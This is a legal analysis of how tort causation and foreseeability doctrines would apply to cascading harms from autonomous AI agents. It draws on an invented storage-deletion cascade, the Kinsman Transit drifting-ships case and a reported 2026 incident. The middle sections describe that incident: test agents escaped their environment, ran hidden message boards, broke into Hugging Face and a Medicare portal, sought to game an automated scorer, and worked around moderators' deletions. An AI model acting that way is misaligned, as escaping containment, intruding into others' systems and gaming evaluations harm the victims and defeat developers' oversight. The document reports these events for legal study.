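# How Tort Causation Limits Would Handle Cascading Harms from Autonomous AI Agents

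## What a victim must prove, and an example of a cascade

Tort law requires a person or company that wrongfully harms someone to pay for the harm. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists its purposes as compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring conduct that may cause them, and punishing. Courts reserve punitive damages for particularly bad behaviour, so ordinary cases are about compensation and deterrence.

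The same two aims apply when the wrongdoer is a company whose AI system has caused harm. An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. A mistake by the agent may cause a cascading harm, in which the loss spreads from the first failure through a chain of other systems, firms and people. If the company behind the agent does not have to pay for these losses, the hospital, the shop or the shop's staff must bear them unless they have insurance. The company then also has less reason to be careful. In autumn 2026, the year in which OpenAI's agents intruded into the AI platform Hugging Face, US senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they based their argument on deterrence,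 saying liability would give the companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the tort of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. In nearly every state, the plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove five things and loses the case if any one of them is not proved.

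The first element is duty, a legal obligation to take care towards a person or class of people. The judge decides whether it exists. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under its Third Restatement of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. For other kinds of harm, the plaintiff must find another basis for the duty. A person also generally has no duty to protect others from a danger that someone else created.

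Next comes breach, a failure to act as a reasonable person would have acted in the circumstances. A federal court put the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the loss it would have prevented, and L the size of that loss. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million, P × L comes to $10,000. Leaving out a $2,000 safeguard is then a breach, and leaving out a $50,000 one is not.

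The plaintiff must also show that the breach was a but-for cause, meaning a cause without which the harm would not have happened. Robertson (2009) explains that the plaintiff names an injury and the wrongful conduct, and the court asks whether the conduct was necessary for the injury. The evidence must persuade the jury that it more likely than not was, a standard lawyers often express as a probability above fifty percent.

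Taken alone, the but-for test would make a careless person pay for every harm that followed from the carelessness. Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrong. The name fits poorly because the defendant's act is often not the nearest cause of the injury. According to Open Casebook, an online source of law-school textbooks, the Third Restatement therefore uses the term "scope of liability" instead. Under the Restatement's test, a defendant pays only for harms that came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

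A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability, even though the first wrong was a but-for cause of the harm. A foreseeable later act, even a crime, usually does not relieve the first wrongdoer. A Colorado appeals court applied this rule in a rescuer's suit against a taxi company, as the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted. The Third Restatement drops the term "superseding cause" but, according to Open Casebook, reaches much the same results.

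Last, the victim must prove damage of a kind that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage clearly qualify. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the victim's own body or property, such as a café's lost takings when a burst pipe closes the street. Courts usually refuse to award damages for it in negligence, under the economic loss rule.

### Foreseeability, three times over

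Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of the relevant kind. It is not a separate element, but courts use it to decide duty, breach, and proximate cause. Cardi, in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), calls the result "a vexing, crisscrossed morass". The concept has kept so little fixed meaning that a torts professor he cites tells students it might as well be called "strawberry shortcake".

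Foreseeability causes the least trouble in deciding breach. The jury considers what sorts of injury the conduct might have caused, and how likely and how serious they were, and ignores what actually happened. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and pass out while driving home. One knocks over a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally negligent because they created the same range of foreseeable dangers, although the second will owe far more in damages.

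To decide proximate cause, the jury looks instead at the particular injury to the particular plaintiff. The usual illustration is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia to the Privy Council in London. A ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. This was careless, because anyone could have foreseen that the oil would congeal on the docks and interfere with their use. A spark from a welder's torch then lit some floating cotton, which ignited the oil, and the plaintiff's dock burned. The court concluded that nobody could have foreseen oil on water catching fire, so the shipowner did not have to pay for the dock, even though the crew's negligence had caused the damage.

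The jury decides both of those questions. A judge may take them from the jury only on finding that no reasonable jury could decide for the plaintiff, though appeal courts have been quicker to overturn juries on proximate cause than on breach. The judge, however, decides duty from the start. If the judge finds that the defendant owed no duty because harm to this plaintiff was unforeseeable, the case can end before a jury has heard any evidence.

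The disagreement about where foreseeability belongs goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because harm to her was not reasonably foreseeable. Judge William Andrews argued in dissent that people owe a duty of care to others generally, and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, where a jury can weigh it.

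Most states still follow Cardozo at least in having judges consider foreseeability when they decide duty. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) lists Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky among the states that have stopped. Practice varies a good deal among the rest. Cardi's 2011 survey, on which Abungu relies, found that most courts examine the individual plaintiff's injury or risk even at the duty stage, and that only a handful consistently ask whether the conduct created a general category of danger.

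An AI company would much prefer a detailed inquiry into whether the harm was foreseeable. The exact way an agent causes a disaster will often be new, so a lawyer who describes every step can make almost any outcome look like a freak accident. The victim's lawyer will describe the danger in general terms. Courts have long disputed how specifically a defendant must have foreseen the harm, and some of the best-known judicial reasoning on the question comes from litigation over ships that drifted down a river in Buffalo.

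The difference between judge and jury can be overstated. Cardi, who wanted to remove foreseeability from the duty question, expected few verdicts to change. Judges who could no longer dismiss a weak case for lack of duty would dismiss it because no reasonable jury could find proximate cause, or would have to state openly the policy reason they had hidden behind the word "unforeseeable."

### Liability without carelessness

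Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities and, in part, to defective products. In a product claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused an injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that one reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than an injured consumer can.

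US courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character Technologies, treating its chatbot as a product rather than a service. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the ruling as "a complete game-changer", but it came early, on a motion to dismiss, and the parties later settled. OpenAI has since told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. Even if AI systems were clearly products, product liability would have gaps, since an agent that a developer uses only inside its own business has no buyer. The European Union has answered the question by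 legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one regime can suit every case and would assign different uses of AI, and different harms, to negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation.

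### What makes an agent different

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares ordinary software to a vending machine, where a programmer has fixed in advance what happens when somebody inserts a coin and presses a button. He calls a system autonomous, in a non-philosophical sense, when its developers and deployers have not entirely determined its behaviour beforehand.

Abungu borrows a five-level scale of autonomy from the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. A level 0 system only processes what a person gives it. At level 1 it chooses between paths that people have laid out, and at level 2 it can pick its own tools, but people still control the task and the order of work. The legal questions about cascades mostly begin at level 3, from which point a person sets the goal and the system decides how and when to act. A level 4 system can write and run new code without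 human prompting.

Four features of such agents affect how far a mistake can spread. First, an agent works through many steps, and individually safe actions can combine to cause harm, so there may be no single step a supervisor would have objected to. Second, it has tools that let it run code or operate a website, so its errors change things in the world without anyone acting on them first. Third, it often has access to systems that several organisations share. Fourth, it deals with other agents, including helpers it creates for parts of a job. Abungu points out that each new helper can go wrong in its own way and makes oversight harder.

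These features let a defendant argue that if the people who built an agent could not predict what it would do, a "reasonable person" could not have foreseen it either. Some writers have gone further and suggested that a learning system's behaviour might be so unpredictable that it counts as a superseding cause, which would relieve the system's maker of liability. Kowert discusses this suggestion in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017).

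Abungu answers that the unpredictability comes from developers' choices. They could build systems that are easier to interpret and predict, but they often favour accuracy and efficiency instead, so it would be unfair to let them use unpredictability as an excuse. He wants courts to treat injuries caused by an autonomous agent's malfunction, misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended) or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. This seems right for a company that designed its agent, but less convincing for a small firm that bought one. Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He argues that existing negligence law can cope, with some refinement, as long as a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. A 2025 California statute already bars the crudest version of the defence, which is that the AI acted autonomously.

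Abungu, however, explicitly limits his proposal to personal injury. Herbosch criticizes writing on AI liability because it tends to concentrate on physical harm, which only a small fraction of the systems in use could cause. A failure in a shared computer system may injure a few people and cost many others money, and those others may be unable to recover even if courts interpret foreseeability generously. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. The loss is easily foreseeable, but under current doctrine the customer has no negligence claim, because a duty to avoid causing economic loss exists only in narrow circumstances.

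### An invented cascade

The following example and its figures are invented. A company builds a maintenance agent and runs it on a storage system that many organisations share. While trying to clear a storage fault, the agent finds a large volume that looks idle, classifies it as a leftover copy, and deletes it to free space. The volume held another firm's live scheduling database, which hospitals and shops across several states rely on to book operations, deliveries and shifts.

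By morning, hospitals are postponing surgery, and some patients get worse while they wait. Many shops stay shut because they cannot tell which staff or deliveries are due. They send hourly staff home unpaid and cancel orders from suppliers who have never heard of the database. Other firms' AI purchasing agents then treat the empty schedules as a collapse in demand and cancel contracts. Once the cause is public, thousands of firms that lost nothing pay for extra backups and audits in case it happens to them.

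| Loss | Who bears it, and what it is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | The database owner: lost data and repairs | $4 million |
| B | Patients: injuries from delayed operations | $6 million |
| C | The owner's contract customers: lost income | $30 million |
| D | Strangers such as suppliers and hourly staff: lost income | $45 million |
| E | Firms hit when other firms' agents reacted to the missing data | $10 million |
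| F | Thousands of firms: precautions bought afterwards | $5 million |
| | **Total** | **$100 million** |

Suppose the company was careless, perhaps because it let the agent delete shared data without human review. The deletion is a but-for cause of every harm in the table, but the harms differ in ways that matter to a court. Only B involves bodily injury. C and D, which make up three quarters of the total, are lost income with no injury to the claimant's own body or property. E resulted from decisions by machines that the company neither built nor ran, and the firms in F chose to spend the money.

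Each of the seven cases or groups of cases below bears on one or more of these lines. For instance, the Aliso Canyon gas leak case involved businesses in much the same position as those in D, and the New York and Texas blackout cases involved injured people like those in B.

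## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: the first large test

The closest real event to that cascade began in spring 2026, inside OpenAI's research environment. In July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped that environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A small nonprofit sued OpenAI over the breach in September, and the State of California followed in November. Neither plaintiff seeks compensation for anyone the agents harmed.

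### From a note in May to a breach in July

OpenAI was training research models that it never meant to release. Many of the agents running on them had no access to the internet or to one another, but could use an internal service for installing software. On May 12 an agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the note as the first entry on what became an unauthorised message board. On May 26 an agent reached the internet through the same service, and by the end of the month an OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In late June agents obtained administrator rights over the service, and on July 4 they used it so heavily that it stopped working.

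In response to the outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident on July 5, closed off one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI system must break into pieces of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. The company ran the benchmark with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure how well the models could hack. Agents stuck on the hard tasks began looking for help on outside services. On July 9 one of them took control of an application owned by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The next day an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed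 on the internet, and by July 13 agents had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already generate the answers the test asked for. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers as honestly earned. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the intrusion improved no scores. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied and covered only July 7 to 13, so OpenAI remains the main source on the warning signs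 before that week.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the attack. It disclosed this publicly on July 21. The company has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

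### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI reviewed its records and found an earlier breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an internal agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message about a day and a half later.

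The damage seems to have been small. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government said the agent had reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and began an inquiry that would consider criminal charges.

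In one way, the Medicare breach is a harder case for negligence law than the attack on Hugging Face, because the hacking was harder to foresee. The agent in June was doing desk research, whereas the agents in July were taking a hacking test with their safeguards lowered, so a reasonable developer would have had hacking in mind. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI apparently did not know of it until August. To use it as a warning that OpenAI should have heeded, a plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable company would have been watching closely enough to know.

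### Who lost what

Hugging Face suffered the most harm. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's staff then had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. In a statement updated through late July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services without permission. The models only read the contents of two of these accounts, but used the other two to relay traffic and store data. OpenAI had seen no sign of wider harm to those services.

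Some of the other losses fell on people outside the AI industry. Fortune (2026) describes a little-used German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as another message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, an agent posted a way for the others to continue.

The cascade could have been far larger if the harm had spread widely among Hugging Face's 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients, according to figures that Nvidia gave reporters and Fortune (2026) published. Some of these users presumably owned the private data that the agents copied, but none appears to have publicly reported a financial loss. The public's losses are even vaguer, and are mostly money and time spent guarding against the next such attack.

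Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of the damage. The largest sum mentioned publicly is the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide for building defences. He did not present it as an estimate of damage. The only loss anyone has quantified in court is some staff time at a nonprofit that the agents had no contact with.

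The incident produced versions of two losses from the invented cascade, the direct victim's repairs (A) and other people's precautions (F). It caused no known injuries to patients (B) and no known loss of income among Hugging Face's customers (C) or strangers (D). Hugging Face caught the intrusion before any of that could happen, so the courts now hearing the two cases will not have to decide who pays for losses in the middle of a chain.

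### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access one, without permission. Only the owner or lessee of the affected system or data can sue for damages under that law. LASST owned neither, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition.

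A private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the allegation in LASST's complaint that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy, as long as that time was separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST must persuade a judge that its briefings about the hack are a comparable response.

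The word "knowingly" is probably a bigger obstacle. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The observations in late May are some evidence of willful blindness, but knowing that agents have got onto the internet is not the same as knowing that they are breaking into a particular company. English law has the same difficulty. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that the main offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and that carelessly releasing a system capable of gaining such access may not be a crime.

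Even if LASST wins completely, Hugging Face and others affected by the agents will receive no money. The Unfair Competition Law does not offer damages, and LASST has not asked for any. It wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents, and it wants OpenAI to pay its lawyers' fees. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

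### California's suit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also uses the Unfair Competition Law and adds a claim of public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The opioid litigation, discussed later, tested how broadly governments can apply public nuisance law.

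Bonta's lawyers describe the attack as "entirely foreseeable". They argue that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards, put them in a flawed test environment and did not watch them properly. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. They say OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI says its own security alert revealed the breach and that it then notified Hugging Face. These are allegations, and the state complains that OpenAI has so far given it little beyond blog posts and redacted messages.

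The state describes the danger broadly, as a plaintiff should. An agent built to be good at hacking, tested without its safeguards and able to reach the internet, might well hack somebody. OpenAI has called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", which can also be true, because a kind of harm can be foreseeable before it has happened to anyone. On the day it announced its responsibility, OpenAI expected such incidents to become more common. If the defence describes the danger narrowly enough, as hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company in order to fool a scoring check that did not exist, then nobody foresaw it.

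OpenAI's first public reply was that the state had singled it out. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that the company's spokesperson said other major AI firms have faced similar challenges and promised to keep working with the state. The comparison with other firms could help OpenAI on breach, since a company that took its industry's usual precautions looks less careless. But it would hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because if several developers were having trouble controlling their agents, an escape was a known risk of the business.

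The state is asking for an order to end the nuisance, an injunction on OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Penalties of this sort go into public funds, so neither Hugging Face nor the owner of the hijacked Modal application would receive them.

Other governments and campaigners have also acted, again without seeking to compensate victims. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. On November 12 four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other developers. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they aim to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. As of early December, no news outlet seems to have reported a ruling in LASST's case or in California's.

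### What section 1714.46 takes away from the defendant

LASST anticipates the reply that the agents did the hacking and OpenAI did not. To answer it, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill with chatbots in mind, and her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions children whom AI had coaxed into harming themselves. But the law's definition of artificial intelligence, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments, so an agent that breaks into servers easily qualifies.

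The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, call this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The next subsection, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, preserves any other "affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It also preserves evidence of comparative fault, meaning other people's share of the blame, which can reduce what the defendant pays. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defences and evidence survive.

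Causation and foreseeability therefore both remain open to the defendant. OpenAI cannot argue to a California jury that it is not liable because the agents acted on their own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected agents to do what these did. Both arguments would rest on nearly the same evidence, logs of agents making decisions that nobody had asked them to make. A judge will have to decide when that evidence is being used to dispute foreseeability and when it is being used for the forbidden defense. The most natural reading is that an agent's decision cannot be a superseding cause just because the agent made it, but that an unforeseeable decision still might be.

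Under the section, LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a negligence plaintiff must still prove every element of negligence.

Another gap would matter for loss E in the example, the contracts that other firms' purchasing agents cancelled. The wording covers only AI that the defendant developed, modified or used, and the company that ran the maintenance agent did not develop, modify or use the purchasing agents. The company could still blame those agents, or the firms that deployed them, for the $10 million loss.

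### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has a better claim than LASST. Because it owns the servers, it can sue for damages under the computer crime law, which expressly covers the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. It would face the same difficulty with the statute's "knowingly" requirement. A negligence claim would avoid that difficulty because it requires carelessness rather than knowledge.

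On breach, the plaintiff's lawyers would ask how much of a burden it would have been for OpenAI to keep the tests offline, or to delay restarting them until somebody understood the events of May and June. This burden is B in the Carroll Towing formula, and most of it would have been lost research time. OpenAI has since accepted slower research, announcing stricter controls in July "at the cost of research velocity". Courts generally do not admit repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but the statement suggests that the burden was bearable. The formula weighs that burden against the possible loss, which included a break-in at a company with 200,000 business clients.

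The claim has weak points. Product liability is unlikely to help, since OpenAI did not sell the research model. Courts disagree about whether copied or corrupted data counts as damaged property. If a court decides that it doesn't, OpenAI could argue that the clean-up cost is pure economic loss. OpenAI could also point to the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's software as comparative fault. None of these problems looks fatal to the claim, and companies often bring weaker cases.

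Whitmer told WIRED that LASST had gone ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons". He did not explain them in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes, but some are easy to guess. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, gave it access to a restricted programme for defensive use of OpenAI's models, and helped with its report on the breach. When OpenAI admitted responsibility, Delangue thanked it for its collaboration. According to TechSpot, he later asked for computing power and full records of what the models had done, instead of taking legal action. In early September, Nvidia made a $13 billion deal to buy Hugging Face. Fortune lists OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers, so Nvidia has little reason to let its new subsidiary sue OpenAI. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security failings in detail.

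The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that nothing obliges OpenAI to meet Delangue's requests, and that paying would set a price for a type of accident likely to recur. Hugging Face may still change its mind and sue, since the computer crime law allows three years to do so. For now, the company with the strongest claim has commercial reasons not to pursue it. Other direct victims of AI developers may often be in the same position, because the firms whose systems an agent can reach are likely to be the developer's customers, suppliers or partners.

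### Who can recover the cost of precautions?

Loss F in the example is the $5 million that unharmed firms spend on precautions. The California Attorney General argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay for such precautions against AI companies' unsafe experiments. LASST likewise calls it an unfair business practice to create a danger and leave others to pay for protection. According to Lotz, LASST refers to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

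Tort law reimburses such spending only for people close to the wrong. Hugging Face could claim the cost of checking its servers. A user whose private data the agents copied would have a harder case but might still win. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), a federal appeals court let a supermarket's customers claim the cost of replacement bank cards and identity-theft insurance after thieves stole a large batch of card details and used some of them.

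A firm that the agent never reached cannot make that argument. Its spending is pure economic loss, and it chose to spend the money. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others had paid to avoid government surveillance that they feared but could not show was imminent. The US Supreme Court held that people cannot give themselves grounds for a federal lawsuit by spending money in this way. State courts may set their own rules about who can sue, but they too require actual damage in negligence cases.

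LASST's diverted hours are an expense of this type, even though the agents never attacked LASST. If the court accepts them, such spending could give a plaintiff standing to sue in California under the Unfair Competition Law. A successful plaintiff would get an injunction but no refund. California's nuisance claim might produce money for reducing the danger, but that money would not necessarily reimburse each firm for its new backups.

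There is also a fair argument for making firms bear loss F themselves. OpenAI expects many other models, some of them open-source, to have similar hacking abilities soon. If it is right, firms would have needed much of this protection anyway, and the breach only made them buy it earlier. The but-for test would then prevent firms from recovering much of the cost, even if the economic loss rule did not. This argument does not cover costs tied to the one incident, such as a firm's search of its own records for traces of OpenAI's agents. But each firm's share of those costs would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Divided among 5,000 firms, the $5 million in the example comes to $1,000 each.

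## The drifting ships of Buffalo: how specifically must harm be foreseen?

California's case against OpenAI may depend on whether the court describes the danger broadly or narrowly. Judges argued over the same question in the 1960s, after two drifting ships and a broken bridge dammed a river in Buffalo, New York.

### The night of January 21, 1959

In winter, Great Lakes ships were tied up along the Buffalo River without power, each with only a shipkeeper aboard. On January 21, 1959, rain and a thaw followed a freeze. The Weather Bureau issued warnings, and that evening the ice jams upstream broke up. Friendly (1964), a judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounted what happened next in *Petitions of the Kinsman Transit Company*.

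The Kinsman Transit Company's steamer *MacGilvray Shiras* was moored at a grain elevator about three miles above Buffalo's Michigan Avenue lift bridge. More than half its length stuck out beyond the dock, just below a bend. From about 10 p.m., ice piled up between the bow and the bank. One mooring cable ran to a "deadman", an anchor buried in the shore. The elevator's operator, Continental Grain, was at fault for not securing it properly. The deadman came out of the ground, the other lines broke, and at about 10:40 the ship drifted away stern first. Its shipkeeper had done nothing about the anchors for the previous forty minutes, and when he tried to drop them, they jammed.

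Around 11 p.m. the *Shiras* hit another steamer, the *Michael K. Tewksbury*, and knocked it loose. The *Tewksbury*'s shipkeeper had left at about five. Both ships drifted towards the bridge. The bridge crew had received a telephone warning at about 10:48, and raising the bridge took little more than two minutes. But the operator on the early shift was apparently still in a tavern, and his replacement arrived only shortly before a second call. The bridge had just begun to rise when the *Tewksbury* hit it at 11:17. A tower fell, and the two ships jammed across the channel. Water and ice backed up behind them and flooded properties along nearly three miles of river.

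The trial judge held Kinsman, Continental and the City of Buffalo equally liable to the innocent victims of the disaster at the bridge. He cleared the *Tewksbury*'s owner, partly because the absent shipkeeper could not have prevented the crash even if he had been aboard. A maritime statute let Kinsman limit its liability to the value of the *Shiras* and its freight, $76,788.45, plus whatever Kinsman recovered from the city.

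### Why the flooded owners won

Friendly quickly rejected Kinsman and Continental's argument that the city's failure to raise the bridge relieved them of responsibility for everything that happened there. He reasoned that someone whose negligence sets a dangerous force in motion remains liable to innocent people even if somebody else negligently fails to stop it. He called the idea that only the last wrongful act can be a cause "as faulty in logic as it is wanting in fairness". In the invented cascade, then, the company that ran the maintenance agent could not escape liability merely because the database owner had kept no usable backup.

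Responsibility sometimes passes entirely to the later party. Friendly distinguished an earlier case in which a tug negligently rammed a barge, and the man in charge of the barge then let workers load it with coal without checking for damage. The tug's owner did not have to pay for the lost coal. A storage contract that made customers responsible for their own backups would give an AI company a similar argument against those customers. The argument would be weaker against hospital patients, who never agreed to the contract.

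The city offered a different defence, that nobody expected ships to move on that river on a winter night, so a prudent city might have sent the bridge crew home. Friendly thought this argument would have been impressive in an ordinary negligence case. But a federal regulation required the bridge to open promptly for any vessel, day or night, except at a few set times, and that settled the standard of care.

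The defendants' last argument was that the harm was unforeseeable, and it relied on *Palsgraf*. Friendly read that case narrowly. The parcel that injured Helen Palsgraf was wrapped in newspaper, and nothing about it suggested that dropping it could hurt anyone some distance away, whereas a loosely moored ship on a fast river is an obvious danger to everything downstream. He also borrowed Cardozo's device of imagining that the defendant had acted on purpose. A guard who deliberately threw the parcel down would still not have seemed to threaten Palsgraf, but a city that deliberately kept its bridge shut as two ships drifted toward it would plainly have threatened the people whose property then flooded. It did not matter that nobody could have identified those people in advance.

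The remaining objection was that nobody could have foreseen a flood, even if the owners were foreseeable victims of some kind of harm. Friendly thought the city could have foreseen one, since the ships were 425 and 525 feet long and the channel at the bridge was 177 feet wide. Continental's objection was stronger, because a badly built mooring is much further removed from a dam. Friendly admitted that, with hindsight, one could call each link in the chain foreseeable, but he refused to do so because that analysis "would render 'foreseeable' almost anything that has in fact occurred".

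Friendly held Continental liable on another ground. The current, the ice and the mass of the ship made care necessary, and those same forces did the damage, which was of the same general sort that anyone would have expected. In such a case, he held, a defendant is liable even if nobody could have foreseen the exact course of events or the size of the loss. He reasoned that a person who runs a large risk of small damage usually also runs a small risk of greater damage of the same sort, and he saw no reason why the additional risk should reduce that person's liability.

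Judge Leonard Moore dissented on the flood claims. He could foresee a drifting ship striking other ships, piers and bridges, but he wrote that no bridge operator would think of a bridge as a potential dam. He compared the sequence to one of Rube Goldberg's cartoon contraptions and accused the majority of reasoning that the flood must have been foreseeable because it had happened. He also objected to Friendly's remark that it was fairer for Buffalo's taxpayers to share the loss than for the flood victims to bear it, which he thought would turn courts into a vast insurance company. His main complaint was that the limit depends on the particular judge, and the panel's own disagreement over the same facts makes that complaint hard to answer.

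### Why the grain companies lost

The wreckage disrupted traffic on the river for about two months. The grain company Cargill had 336,000 bushels of wheat on a ship below the bridge, but its elevators were above the bridge. It had promised to deliver 124,000 bushels by the end of March, so it bought replacement wheat in the Midwest. A court-appointed commissioner put Cargill's extra transport costs at $30,231.38 and added $8,232 for interest on the wheat it could not use. Another company, Cargo Carriers, spent $1,590.40 on rented equipment to unload corn from a ship that ice had cut off from its dock. The tugs that normally broke up such ice were stuck below the wreckage.

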